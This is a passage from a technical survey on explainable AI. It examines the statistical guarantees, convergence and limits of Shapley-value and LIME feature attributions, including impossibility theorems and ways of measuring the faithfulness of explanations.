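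The stated failure probability of one in a million is also doubtful because it relies on the far tail of the normal approximation, where that approximation is least accurate. The proof allows for errors in many features but not for repeated checking. The explainer checks its stopping condition after every round, and each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. If two scores are equal and a user tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal-sized batches, the chance of declaring a difference at some point is about 19%.

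The guarantee covers which features are on the list but not their order. If the order matters, Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running the method again for each k from 1 upwards.

### Testing the order

Goldwasser and Hooker test rankings without a margin ε. Their first procedure takes an existing explanation and tests whether the highest-scoring feature really ranks above all the others, then whether the second really ranks above the rest, and so on until a test fails. If the first K tests succeed, the order of the top K features is correct with probability at least 1 − α. A second procedure tests only whether the right features are in the top K. The tests account for the user picking the top feature after seeing the scores, which avoids a separate correction for every pair of features. The tests assume independent, unbiased, normally distributed estimates with known variances.

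They ran the procedures on neural networks for five data sets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. They took the most common ranking across runs as the truth. In all 60 combinations of settings, the error rate stayed at or below α, even for the worst input. These combinations included KernelSHAP, whose scores are not independent.

The tests often confirmed little. On German Credit, more than a quarter of the inputs had no verified feature at α = 0.05. The median input had one verified rank at that level and two at α = 0.2.

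Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that keep sampling until the top K features are verified, and the two handle repeated checking differently. One of them, SPRT-SHAP, uses a sequential test based on Abraham Wald's 1945 work. Its threshold is strict enough to allow any number of checks, so it takes longer to run. At α = 0.1, it failed to verify the order of the top five features for some inputs in each of the five data sets.

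StableSHAP discards the samples for two features whenever it can't tell them apart, then draws new samples using the formula above. It needed fewer samples than SPRT-SHAP in most cases. For one person in a census data set, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which ranked first by a wide margin. But drawing new samples doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated checking, because each new test of a nearly tied pair is another chance of a false result. StableSHAP's highest error rates were exactly at the limits, 10% for α = 0.1 and 20% for α = 0.2.

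They also adapted the method to a version of LIME that selects features one at a time. Errors again stayed below the limits, but in two of the five data sets the order of the top five features could not be verified for every input.

### Measuring convergence against a reference

Convergence benchmarks test estimators on problems where a reference answer is available. In Covert and Lee's early comparison, KernelSHAP with paired masks converged fastest on all four data sets. Plain KernelSHAP needed about nine times as many samples on average to reach the same error, and the unbiased version without pairing needed 90 to 17,000 times as many.

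In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues compared the main families of random estimators on boosted trees with 10, 79 and 280 features. They explained one prediction from each model, using a single baseline, and measured the mean squared error against exact scores over 100 runs at each sample size. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that took more samples for the noisier scores did better. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because many features had almost no effect and needed few samples. To test this, they added 100 useless features to the smallest data set, and the methods that took more samples for noisier scores slowed down the least.

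For images, there is usually no exact attribution to check an explanation against. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) compared three methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches. RISE scores a patch by averaging the model's outputs over the masks that keep it. Sobol scores measure how much of the variance in the output a patch accounts for. HSIC, the paper's own method, measures how strongly the output depends on whether the mask keeps the patch. The paper compared each method's shorter runs with that method's own result after 13,000 queries. The HSIC rankings approached their 13,000-query result much faster than the RISE or Sobol rankings approached theirs.

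This shows that HSIC converges quickly, but it doesn't show that HSIC is more accurate, because the three methods estimate different quantities. The references also contain sampling error, probably more for the slower methods.

These 2022 results are now mainly of historical interest because none of the comparisons included the newer regression methods. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators on 15 value functions with 13 to 111 features, using 30 random seeds and mostly 256 to 8,192 queries. It measured errors against exact Shapley values.

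Their own method, ShapleyOG, chooses its masks as it goes. It fits a Gaussian process to the odd part of v to predict the value of each unqueried mask and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then queries the complementary pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the scores. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and sometimes needed only about half as many queries as OddSHAP, the next best. It ranked first on all five value functions with 64 or more features, but around third on one with 13. The language and image models had only 14 to 16 features, so the benchmark provides little evidence about large neural networks.

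Choosing masks this way takes up to a quarter of an hour for 8,192 queries, so the method is worth using only when each query takes about a tenth of a second or longer. It also returns an uncertainty for each score, but this uncertainty depends on the assumptions of the Gaussian process. The explained model's outputs affect the uncertainty only through the settings that the process learns from them.

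### Exact bounds from inside a network

A user with access to the network's weights can compute guaranteed bounds on the Shapley values. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) does this with bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification. It tracks the range of values each layer can produce, which bounds the output for a whole group of masks at once.

In the loan example, income contributes between 0.3 and 0.6 for every set of other features, so its score must lie in that range. The algorithm can narrow the range by splitting the sets according to whether they contain savings. Income always contributes 0.3 to sets without savings and 0.6 to sets with savings. Each group has half the total weight in the Shapley formula, so the score is exactly 0.45, and the algorithm doesn't need to split on postcode. In other cases, it repeats such splits, starting with the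 groups that leave the most uncertainty, until the upper and lower limits meet. If the network is close to linear within each group, this can happen long before the algorithm has examined every mask.

Boetius and colleagues tested it on networks for tabular data, with 100 background rows and a time limit of ten minutes on one GPU. The table gives median times for four of the data sets. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the limits is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

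| Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| 27 | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
| 30 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| 60 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

Evaluating every mask was faster up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. The difficulty depends on more than the number of features. The algorithm never produced tight limits on three data sets with fewer than 60 features, but it found all the exact scores for a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches in 34 seconds, because many masks gave the same output. The difficulty also depends on the type of network. On one data set, the exact calculation took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

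Boetius and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP with as many samples as their GPU's memory allowed, but it could not match this accuracy. They argue that the variance of KernelSHAP can't be judged from a single run, and that the 100 runs they used to measure it took longer than Verified SHAP on two of three data sets. This overstates how long sampling takes, since Covert and Lee estimate the variance from batches within one run.

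The exact scores also made it possible to test estimators on neural networks with more than 20 features. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been on tree models. The regression-adjusted estimator based on boosted trees performed well on some data sets and poorly on others, an inconsistency that earlier tests on large tree models had not shown.

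## Does an exact attribution tell the user how the model behaves?

Suppose an explainer has evaluated every mask against the whole population, so its scores are the exact marginal Shapley values, and one applicant's savings get a score of −0.1. The applicant may want to know whether saving more would raise the chance of approval, and an auditor may want to know whether small differences in savings affect the output at all.

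*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, no way of using the scores alone to answer questions about how the model behaves is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

### Reading the scores as a hypothesis test

The user in this framework knows the applicant's file, the baseline and the class of possible models, and otherwise sees only the attribution scores. They must decide between two hypotheses about what happens to the output when one feature moves within a window around its current value and the others stay fixed. In the recourse task, they decide whether raising the feature gives a higher output on average than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, they decide whether the output stays constant in the window or changes by at least a given amount.

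A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting one of the hypotheses, called the null. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null across all models for which the null is true, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null across all models for which the alternative is true. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Specificity and sensitivity always add up to 1 under random guessing, so the scores help only if some test achieves a higher sum.

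The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to v(all) − v(none), as in Shapley's efficiency axiom.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Integrated gradients, which also use a baseline, have them too if the model is smooth enough. LIME is not complete, since its scores in the loan example summed to 0.86 instead of 0.7. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but do not prove one.

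They also make two assumptions. The feature must be able to take any value in the window, and some of the baseline must lie outside it. The model class must contain models that behave in either of the two ways inside the window and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with piecewise-linear units can represent such models. Under these assumptions, every test satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

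Other writers sometimes cite the theorem for more than it proves. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) refers to it when suggesting that faithful importance scores computed after training may be impossible. But the theorem does not cover gradients, LIME or direct queries to the model.

### The proof for one feature

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. That average depends on the model's outputs everywhere, not only in the window the user is asking about.

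Suppose a model uses only savings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is uniform on that scale, the applicant is at 0.5, and the window runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Three models give the applicant the same output of 0.5:

| Behaviour in the window | Output below 0.4 | Output from 0.4 to 0.6 | Output above 0.6 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.4 | rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
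| Falling | 0.6 | falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three models have a score of 0, so a test that uses only the score rejects the null with the same probability, τ, for each. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − τ and its sensitivity at most τ. This holds for the recourse task, which compares the rising and falling models, and for the spurious-feature task, which compares either of them with the flat one.

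The rising and falling models can also share scores other than zero. If the rising model's output falls with slope 1 above 0.6, reaching 0.2 at the top of the scale, its average drops by 0.08 and its score becomes 0.08. The same change gives the falling model a score of 0.08. If outputs can take any value, a suitable slope outside the window can produce any score. Two models can also behave identically in the window and get different scores, as the original and altered versions of the rising model do.

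For a model with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues make the output depend on only one feature, and linearity reduces the problem to the one above. Their counterexamples therefore contain no interactions. With a single reference applicant, d + 1 queries would explain such a model exactly, so every test can fail even on the models that are easiest to explain. Knowing that the output changes slowly doesn't help either, because no slope in the example is steeper than 1.

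### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem does not show how common failures are. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the one-feature models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the user takes the sign of the score as the sign of the slope. They found that if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the user gets the sign wrong with probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

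For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 0.5. The score is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 2.78. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

The proof also assumes that the baseline has a mean of zero, but the stated result omits this condition. A single baseline value of 0.9 meets the stated condition, but the score is then 0.19a − 0.1 and has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. With a baseline this close to the input, the score is the change in output over a short distance. The main theorem excludes such cases by requiring some of the baseline to lie outside the window.

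### Tests on trained networks

Training might rarely produce models like the counterexamples. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They explained 20 test examples per network.

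They found the true local behaviour by querying the model. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example, varying that feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction. In the recourse task, they compared the model's average output on the upper and lower halves of these values. In the spurious-feature task, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to predict these answers by comparing each attribution score with 40 thresholds, using the signed score for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features.

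SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular tasks, three local methods did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that, like C-LIME, uses noisy copies instead of masked ones. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular models were simple enough for the gradient to describe them over the whole window.

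The thresholds put SHAP at a disadvantage even when the model is linear. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its slope times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with below-average savings therefore gets a negative score for savings even if more savings always help, and a user who reads the minus sign as advice to save less would be wrong. When a feature's values are spread evenly around the average, the sign of its score is no better than chance at showing whether the feature raises or lowers a linear model's output. Dividing the score by the difference between the applicant's value and the average would give the slope exactly.

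The same effect may explain a difference between two versions of integrated gradients. The version with a baseline of zero, which was the average after rescaling, generally did worse than the version with each feature's minimum as the baseline. An applicant's value is never below the minimum, so in a linear model the minimum baseline always gives the right sign.

The theorem covers any rule, including one that divides by the distance from the average, but the experiments did not test that rule. The experiments show that a common way of reading SHAP scores fails on trained networks, but they are weaker evidence against more careful readings.

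The experiments also have some sampling error. For tabular data, the explainer used 500 sampled masks and 100 background rows, which probably gives accurate enough estimates for models with around ten features. For images, it masked groups of pixels, while the tasks were about single pixels, so the image results are weaker evidence about exact Shapley values.

### Asking the model directly

A user with black-box access can query the model on the inputs they are asking about. Two queries are enough to see the effect of one particular change, such as spending the savings in the loan example.

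The recourse task needs more queries because it compares averages. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and raising a feature gives an average output at least 0.1 higher than lowering it. The explainer can draw random pairs of inputs, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered, and average the differences. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 pairs give the right sign with at least 95% probability. The same number is enough if the user wants to move 20 features together, since an average is no harder to estimate in more dimensions.

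Finding out whether the output ever changes is much harder. Suppose p features can each rise by up to r. Let L limit how fast the output can change, so that it never changes by more than L times the largest change in any feature. In this section, ε is the smallest rise in output that the user wants to detect. The test of Bilodeau and colleagues draws m random inputs from the region and reports an effect if any output is above the current one. It never raises a false alarm. If the output does rise by ε somewhere, it must stay above its current level at every input within ε/L of that peak. These inputs form a cube with sides of 2ε/L inside a region with sides of r, so the probability that all m queries miss it is

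(1 − (2ε/(Lr))^p)^m

In their example, L = 1, ε = 0.01 and r = 0.05, so the ratio 2ε/(Lr) is 0.4. They report that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90% for ten features. The formula gives 22,000 queries for ten features and 209 million for 20.

The formula assumes that the whole cube fits inside the region. If the peak is at a corner, only half of each side fits, and the ratio falls to 0.2. The table shows the number of random queries needed for a sensitivity of 90% in both cases. The last column is for a grid with three evenly spaced values per feature. This grid is certain to detect the rise because every input in the region is within ε/L of a grid point.

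| Features moved together | Random queries, peak well inside | Random queries, peak at a corner | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,000 |
| 20 | 209 million | 2.2 × 10^14 | 3.5 billion |

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the explainer chooses each query based on earlier outputs and has access to gradients. With a ratio of 0.4 and 20 features, any test with no false alarms and 90% sensitivity needs at least 944,000 queries. A small bump could be in any of about a million places, as with the model that responds to a single mask.

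Most users have an easier question to answer. Checking 20 features one at a time takes 60 queries on the same grid, but it misses effects that appear only when several features change together. The user also has to know L, which queries alone cannot establish, because the model could always have a steeper, narrower bump between the tested inputs. A user who knows L can use the direct test, but still cannot determine how the model behaves from the Shapley values.

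### What the user has to know about the model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers whether an explanation rules anything out. The user starts with a class of possible models. The prediction for one applicant eliminates some of them, and the explanation may eliminate more. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of outputs on other people that was possible before the explanation. This only has to happen with positive probability on a large random sample of people. The bar is low, because excluding a single pattern counts.

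An applicant's exact marginal Shapley values do not tell the user what outputs a decision tree of unlimited depth gives other people. The scores depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a random sample of other people will almost surely contain nobody who shares an exact feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can assign any output to each person in the sample by placing them in tiny leaves, and still produce the same scores for the applicant. Günther and colleagues proved that this remains true after any finite number of explanations.

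The Shapley values do carry information if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth and the tree has to fit enough other people. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and fitting those people uses all of them, so the scores can no longer be adjusted.

In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value is the value of that feature's own function at x minus the function's average. Although this meaning is clear, the scores are still uninformative if the functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. Each score fixes only how far a function is from its average at one point, and the function can have any shape elsewhere.

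Gradients have a similar limitation. Günther and colleagues showed that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' statement that the gradient always solves a version of the spurious-feature task when the window is small enough, because they choose the window size after the model. For any window fixed in advance, some differentiable model is flat at the applicant's value and steep slightly further away.

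The gradient becomes useful for predicting the model's output if the user knows that it changes by at most β times the distance moved. A prediction based on the gradient is then off by at most βr²/2 at distance r. With β = 2, the error is at most 0.01 for a move of 0.1 and at most 0.25 for a move of 0.5.

Both sets of impossibility results apply to conclusions that must hold for every model in the class. A user who thinks trees with tiny, carefully placed leaves are unlikely could reasonably learn something from the scores. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong guess does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplying facts about the model's complexity with the explanation.

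Linearity is the simplest such fact. Monotonicity also helps if the user knows that higher savings always push the output the same way, whatever the other entries are, but doesn't know which way. With a single reference applicant who has lower savings, every marginal contribution of savings has the same sign, so the user can tell the direction from a nonzero score. Because these contributions cannot cancel, a score of exactly zero means that switching between the two levels of savings leaves the output unchanged for every mask. The user still learns nothing about savings above the applicant's present level.

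### When an irrelevant feature gets the higher score

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and that relevant features can have a value of zero.

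One of their functions could be a lender's rule that judges existing customers by their repayment record and new customers by their income. Suppose an existing customer with a poor record and a high income applies and is refused. Income is irrelevant to this decision because the lender refuses every existing customer with a poor record. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, the exact Shapley values are −0.25 for being an existing customer, −0.375 for the repayment record and +0.125 for income.

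The positive score comes from masks that remove the customer's status, because the explainer then averages over existing and new customers, and a high income helps new ones. The score correctly describes that average, but the customer would be wrong to think that income counted in their favour.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a more extreme case with two features. Rescaled to probabilities, it could be a strange loan model that returns 0.75 whenever income is high. If income is low, it returns 1 for high savings and 0 for low savings. For an applicant with high income and high savings, and with all four combinations equally common, the values are:

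| Features that keep the applicant's values | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.625 |
| income | 0.75 |
| savings | 0.875 |
| both | 0.75 |

Income adds 0.125 when it enters first and removes 0.125 when it enters second, so its Shapley value is 0, and the value for savings is 0.125. But changing this applicant's savings cannot change the output while income stays high, whereas changing income can. Using a single reference applicant with low income and low savings doesn't solve the problem, because savings still scores higher, at 0.5 compared with 0.25 for income.

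People read zeros as evidence of no effect. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But a value of zero can also come from large effects that cancel, as with the income score.

The ranking of features can depend on predictions for people quite unlike the one being explained. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts one for every honours student. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the exact scores are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for coming from a city and −0.5 for studying science. Changing only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, from 4 and 7 activities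 to 2 and 3, gives scores of 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22. Honours status moves from last to first by absolute score, although the tree still predicts one activity for every honours student.

### Replies to the counterexamples

One objection is that nobody would train models like these. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection by pointing to the large number of counterexamples. Neither argument shows how often the problem affects trained models. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports that the complete reversal, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a nonzero score, never occurs among Boolean functions of four variables.

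The problem also occurs in smooth models. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with a limited rate of change in which the second feature has no effect while the first keeps its current value. The Shapley values work out to 0 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. Requiring monotonicity would help more, because it excludes the loan model in which a higher income lowers the output for people with high savings. It would still allow the lender's positive score for income, because a higher income never hurts anyone under the lender's rule.

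Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP that cites discoveries made with it and published in journals such as *Science*. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the most important conclusions drawn using SHAP to be reassessed. A good record suggests that the scores often point researchers towards something worth checking, but an individual applicant can't tell from it whether their own scores are misleading.

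A stronger reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees this decision, while a Shapley value is a feature's share of the gap between the applicant's output and the baseline average. The lender's income score breaks none of Shapley's axioms, since the null-player axiom requires a zero only for features that never change v. A bank can use the scores to divide the gap between two applicants into parts that add up. The mistake is to treat a part of the gap as a statement about what the applicant could change.

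This reply also applies to an earlier criticism by Kumar and colleagues (2020), whom Bilodeau and colleagues cite for simple cases in which exact SHAP scores conflict with human intuition. Such a conflict shows that people expect the scores to mean something else, but intuition alone doesn't settle what the scores should measure.

The critics propose keeping Shapley's rule and changing the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that alternatives that abandon Shapley values can also give unsatisfactory results. The new value function v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. In the strange loan model, income then scores 1 and savings scores 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

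The new scores leave out information that some users want. Suppose the bank in the original loan example approves anyone with an output above 0.6, and each feature can take only the applicant's value or the reference applicant's value. Approval then requires the applicant's values for both income and savings, so each feature scores 0.5. These equal scores don't show that income alone raises the output more than savings alone, as the original scores of 0.45 and 0.25 did.

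Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new scores by permutation sampling. They measured agreement on the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was between 0 and 0.84 across 11 data sets, and below 0.5 on most of them. The two tools estimate different scores, so their rankings could disagree this much even if neither contained any error. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless see the disagreement as further evidence against SHAP.

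For a black-box explainer, the new value function is also harder to evaluate. A single query can show that a set of features is not sufficient, but showing that it is sufficient requires checking every combination of values for the other features. With 20 two-valued features, that takes 524,288 queries for a set with one feature. Without access to the model's internals, nuSHAP treats a set as sufficient if no input in its sample contradicts this. The scores are then exact for the sample but would not reflect a rare exception outside it.

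## Can faithfulness itself be measured from a finite sample?

Proving that an explanation always holds can require querying the model on every possible input, but estimating how often it holds takes far fewer queries. The estimate measures a property of the finished explanation, such as how well it predicts the model's outputs near the input being explained, so it can be made whether or not the explanation's scores have converged.

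### Local fidelity

The linear model that LIME fits can serve as a surrogate g for the model f. Local fidelity is the agreement between their outputs on similar inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it relative to a stated distribution of inputs around the one being explained and measures its opposite, the mean squared disagreement:

E[ (g(X) − f(X))² ]

If f and g both return probabilities, each squared difference lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, with a range of 1, again gives the number of queries:

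m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 738 queries. The count does not depend on the number of features because each query adds one number to a single average.

The formula applies to a surrogate that the explainer fixed before making these queries, because reusing the queries that produced the surrogate would overstate its fidelity. Choosing a surrogate takes more queries than checking one. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) shows that a sample polynomial in k, 1/ε and log d is enough to find a surrogate with at most k nonzero scores whose fidelity is close to the best possible for such surrogates.

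Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the region tested. Burger trained a neural network on two features and explained it at 50 points near its decision boundary. For each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 inputs drawn from a normal distribution around the point and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.054 overall but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell that close, so they had little effect on the average. The logistic surrogate's disagreement was 74% lower overall than that of a surrogate that always returns the same probability, but only 26% lower near the point.

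If a user cares about the inner region and can generate inputs there, querying only those inputs again takes just 738 queries.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Some explanations are reasons rather than formulas, such as "refused because of low income". Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for them:

- **Consistency** is the probability that another person who received the same explanation also received the same decision. It has nothing to do with the statistical consistency of an estimator.
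- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another person to whom the explanation applies received the same decision, even if the bank gave that person a different explanation.

Suppose 100 applicants have a low income. The bank refuses 60 of them and gives low income as the reason. It gives the other 40 different explanations, refusing 30 and approving ten. The explanation "low income" then has a consistency of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.9.

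Explanations can easily score high on consistency without describing how the model works. If a bank told every refused applicant "postcode" and every approved applicant "income", its explanations would score 1, whatever its model used. Exact SHAP scores also have perfect consistency, because they add up to the output minus a constant, so two people with identical scores have identical outputs. Sufficiency is harder to define for SHAP because it is unclear when one person's scores apply to somebody else.

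To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take a sample of n people. For each person, they find the others in the sample who share the explanation (or to whom it applies) and compute the fraction with the same decision. They then average these fractions, counting zero for anyone without a match. The mean squared error is at most

4/n + [ Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) ]²

where p(π) is the share of people who receive explanation π. For consistency, q(π) is the same share, and for sufficiency it is the share of people to whom π applies. The second term comes from people without a match. If K explanations are equally common, a person has no match with probability of about e^(−n/K), so keeping that below 5% takes a sample of about 3K people.

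Dasgupta and colleagues showed the effect with decision trees. They used each tree as its own explanation, with the path to a leaf as the reason, so the true value of both measures was exactly 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached only 0.9 after 4,300 samples. The formula for equally common explanations gives 0.88.

If every explanation is different, the estimate is zero, no matter how faithful the explanations are. This happened to an explainer that highlighted every word of a film review, although its true consistency and sufficiency were 1. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that no other estimator can solve the problem. They constructed two explainers that, with probability 1, give the same explanations on every finite sample, even though consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for one explainer and 0.5 for the other.

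Coarser explanations produce more matches. On the Adult census data, rounding SHAP scores to one decimal place raised their estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. On a chess data set, the same rounding left the estimate at 0.0, while keeping only the signs of the scores raised it to 0.33. These figures apply to the coarsened explanations and also depend on how many inputs still lack a match.

For sparse surrogates, local fidelity bounds a quantity close to sufficiency. Koriche and colleagues consider binary features and a surrogate that uses k of them and matches the model's output for the applicant. Their relevance error is the chance that the model's decision differs from the applicant's among inputs to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives the applicant. On those inputs, the surrogate's error equals the difference between the model's decision and the applicant's. The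 relevance error is therefore at most the overall fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such an input.

That probability is at least the chance that all k features keep their values. If each feature changes independently with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. With five features, the factor is 32 if each changes half the time (σ = 0) and 1.28 if each changes 5% of the time (σ = 3). The argument does not cover LIME, which generally does not reproduce the output at the input it explains.

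### Soft stability

Users often reduce an image explanation to its highest-scoring patches. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) ask whether the model's label for those patches stays the same when other patches of the image are added back. An explanation is hard stable at radius r if adding any set of up to r patches leaves the label unchanged. Soft stability is defined by the stability rate, the fraction of such sets that leave the label unchanged.

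The explainer can estimate this rate by drawing random additions, with the same query formula as for local fidelity. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 150 queries. In an example from an earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, 96.7% of 150 additions of up to four patches to a photograph kept the label, so the true rate is at least 86.7%, with 90% confidence.

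If every sampled addition keeps the label, fewer samples are needed for a stronger statement. When more than a fraction ε of the additions change the label, the probability that m random draws include none of them is at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, 299 draws are enough. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but up to a fraction ε of the additions could still change the label. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation keeps 49. There are 19.2 million ways to add up to four of the rest, so with ε = 0.01, up to about 192,000 additions could change the label.

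The experiments used image classifiers and RoBERTa, a language model. On images, the top quarter of features ranked by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those chosen by two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selection. On text, the methods were hard to tell apart.

The only earlier certification method, MuS, replaces the classifier with its average output over randomly masked copies of the input. It guarantees hard stability without exceptions, but only for the averaged classifier and for radii up to 1/(2λ), where λ is the probability of keeping a feature. Guaranteeing a radius of two requires dropping three-quarters of the features on average, which makes the classifier less accurate.

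A high stability rate does not show that the selected patches explain the original label, because the definition compares each enlarged selection with the selection itself, not with the full photograph. If a model labels the photograph "turtle" and the selected patches "coral reef", the selection can still be perfectly stable. Two queries, one on the photograph and one on the selected patches, are enough to check whether the labels match.

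### Searching for a region where the explanation works

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) fix the required accuracy and search for the region where the surrogate meets it. Their algorithm, Ecertify, looks for the largest w such that the surrogate stays accurate everywhere when each feature moves by up to w in either direction. In most of their tests, the surrogate counts as accurate if it is off by at most 0.25.

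Each round of the search queries random points in a candidate cube, leaving out the part that has already passed. If the surrogate is accurate at all of these points, the algorithm tries a larger cube. If the surrogate is inaccurate at any of them, the algorithm tries a width between the last one that passed and the one that failed. After ten rounds, it returns the largest cube that passed.

Let F be the probability that a uniformly random query lands on a point where the surrogate's accuracy is within ε of its minimum over the region. The probability that m such queries all miss these points is at most e^(−mF), so about 3/F queries are enough to find one with 95% probability. Two other versions of Ecertify have bounds of the same form. Both concentrate queries around selected points, and one selects the points with the worst accuracy so far.

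The user does not know F, and it can be extremely small. In the main synthetic test, the correct w is 1/d, which follows if the model adds up its features and the surrogate gives each a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. With 100 features and a cube twice the correct width, that surrogate fails only towards two opposite corners, and a uniformly random point lands there with probability below 10^-17. Dhurandhar and colleagues nevertheless report nearly correct widths for uniform sampling with up to 10,000 features, which this calculation cannot explain.

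The suggested estimate of F uses the accuracies in the sample, so it will miss any small area of failure that the sample missed. The same run also gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require F. If the surrogate succeeds on all 1,000 queries drawn uniformly from a fixed region, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most 0.3% of the region's volume. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally across ten such rounds raises this bound to 0.53%. Both bounds hold for any number of features.

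A guarantee for every point requires knowing something about the model. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the surrogate matches the model at the applicant's file. If the surrogate's slopes form a vector of length a, its error is at most t within a distance t/(a + L) of the file. For t = 0.25 and a = L = 1, this distance is 0.125, and calculating it takes no queries.

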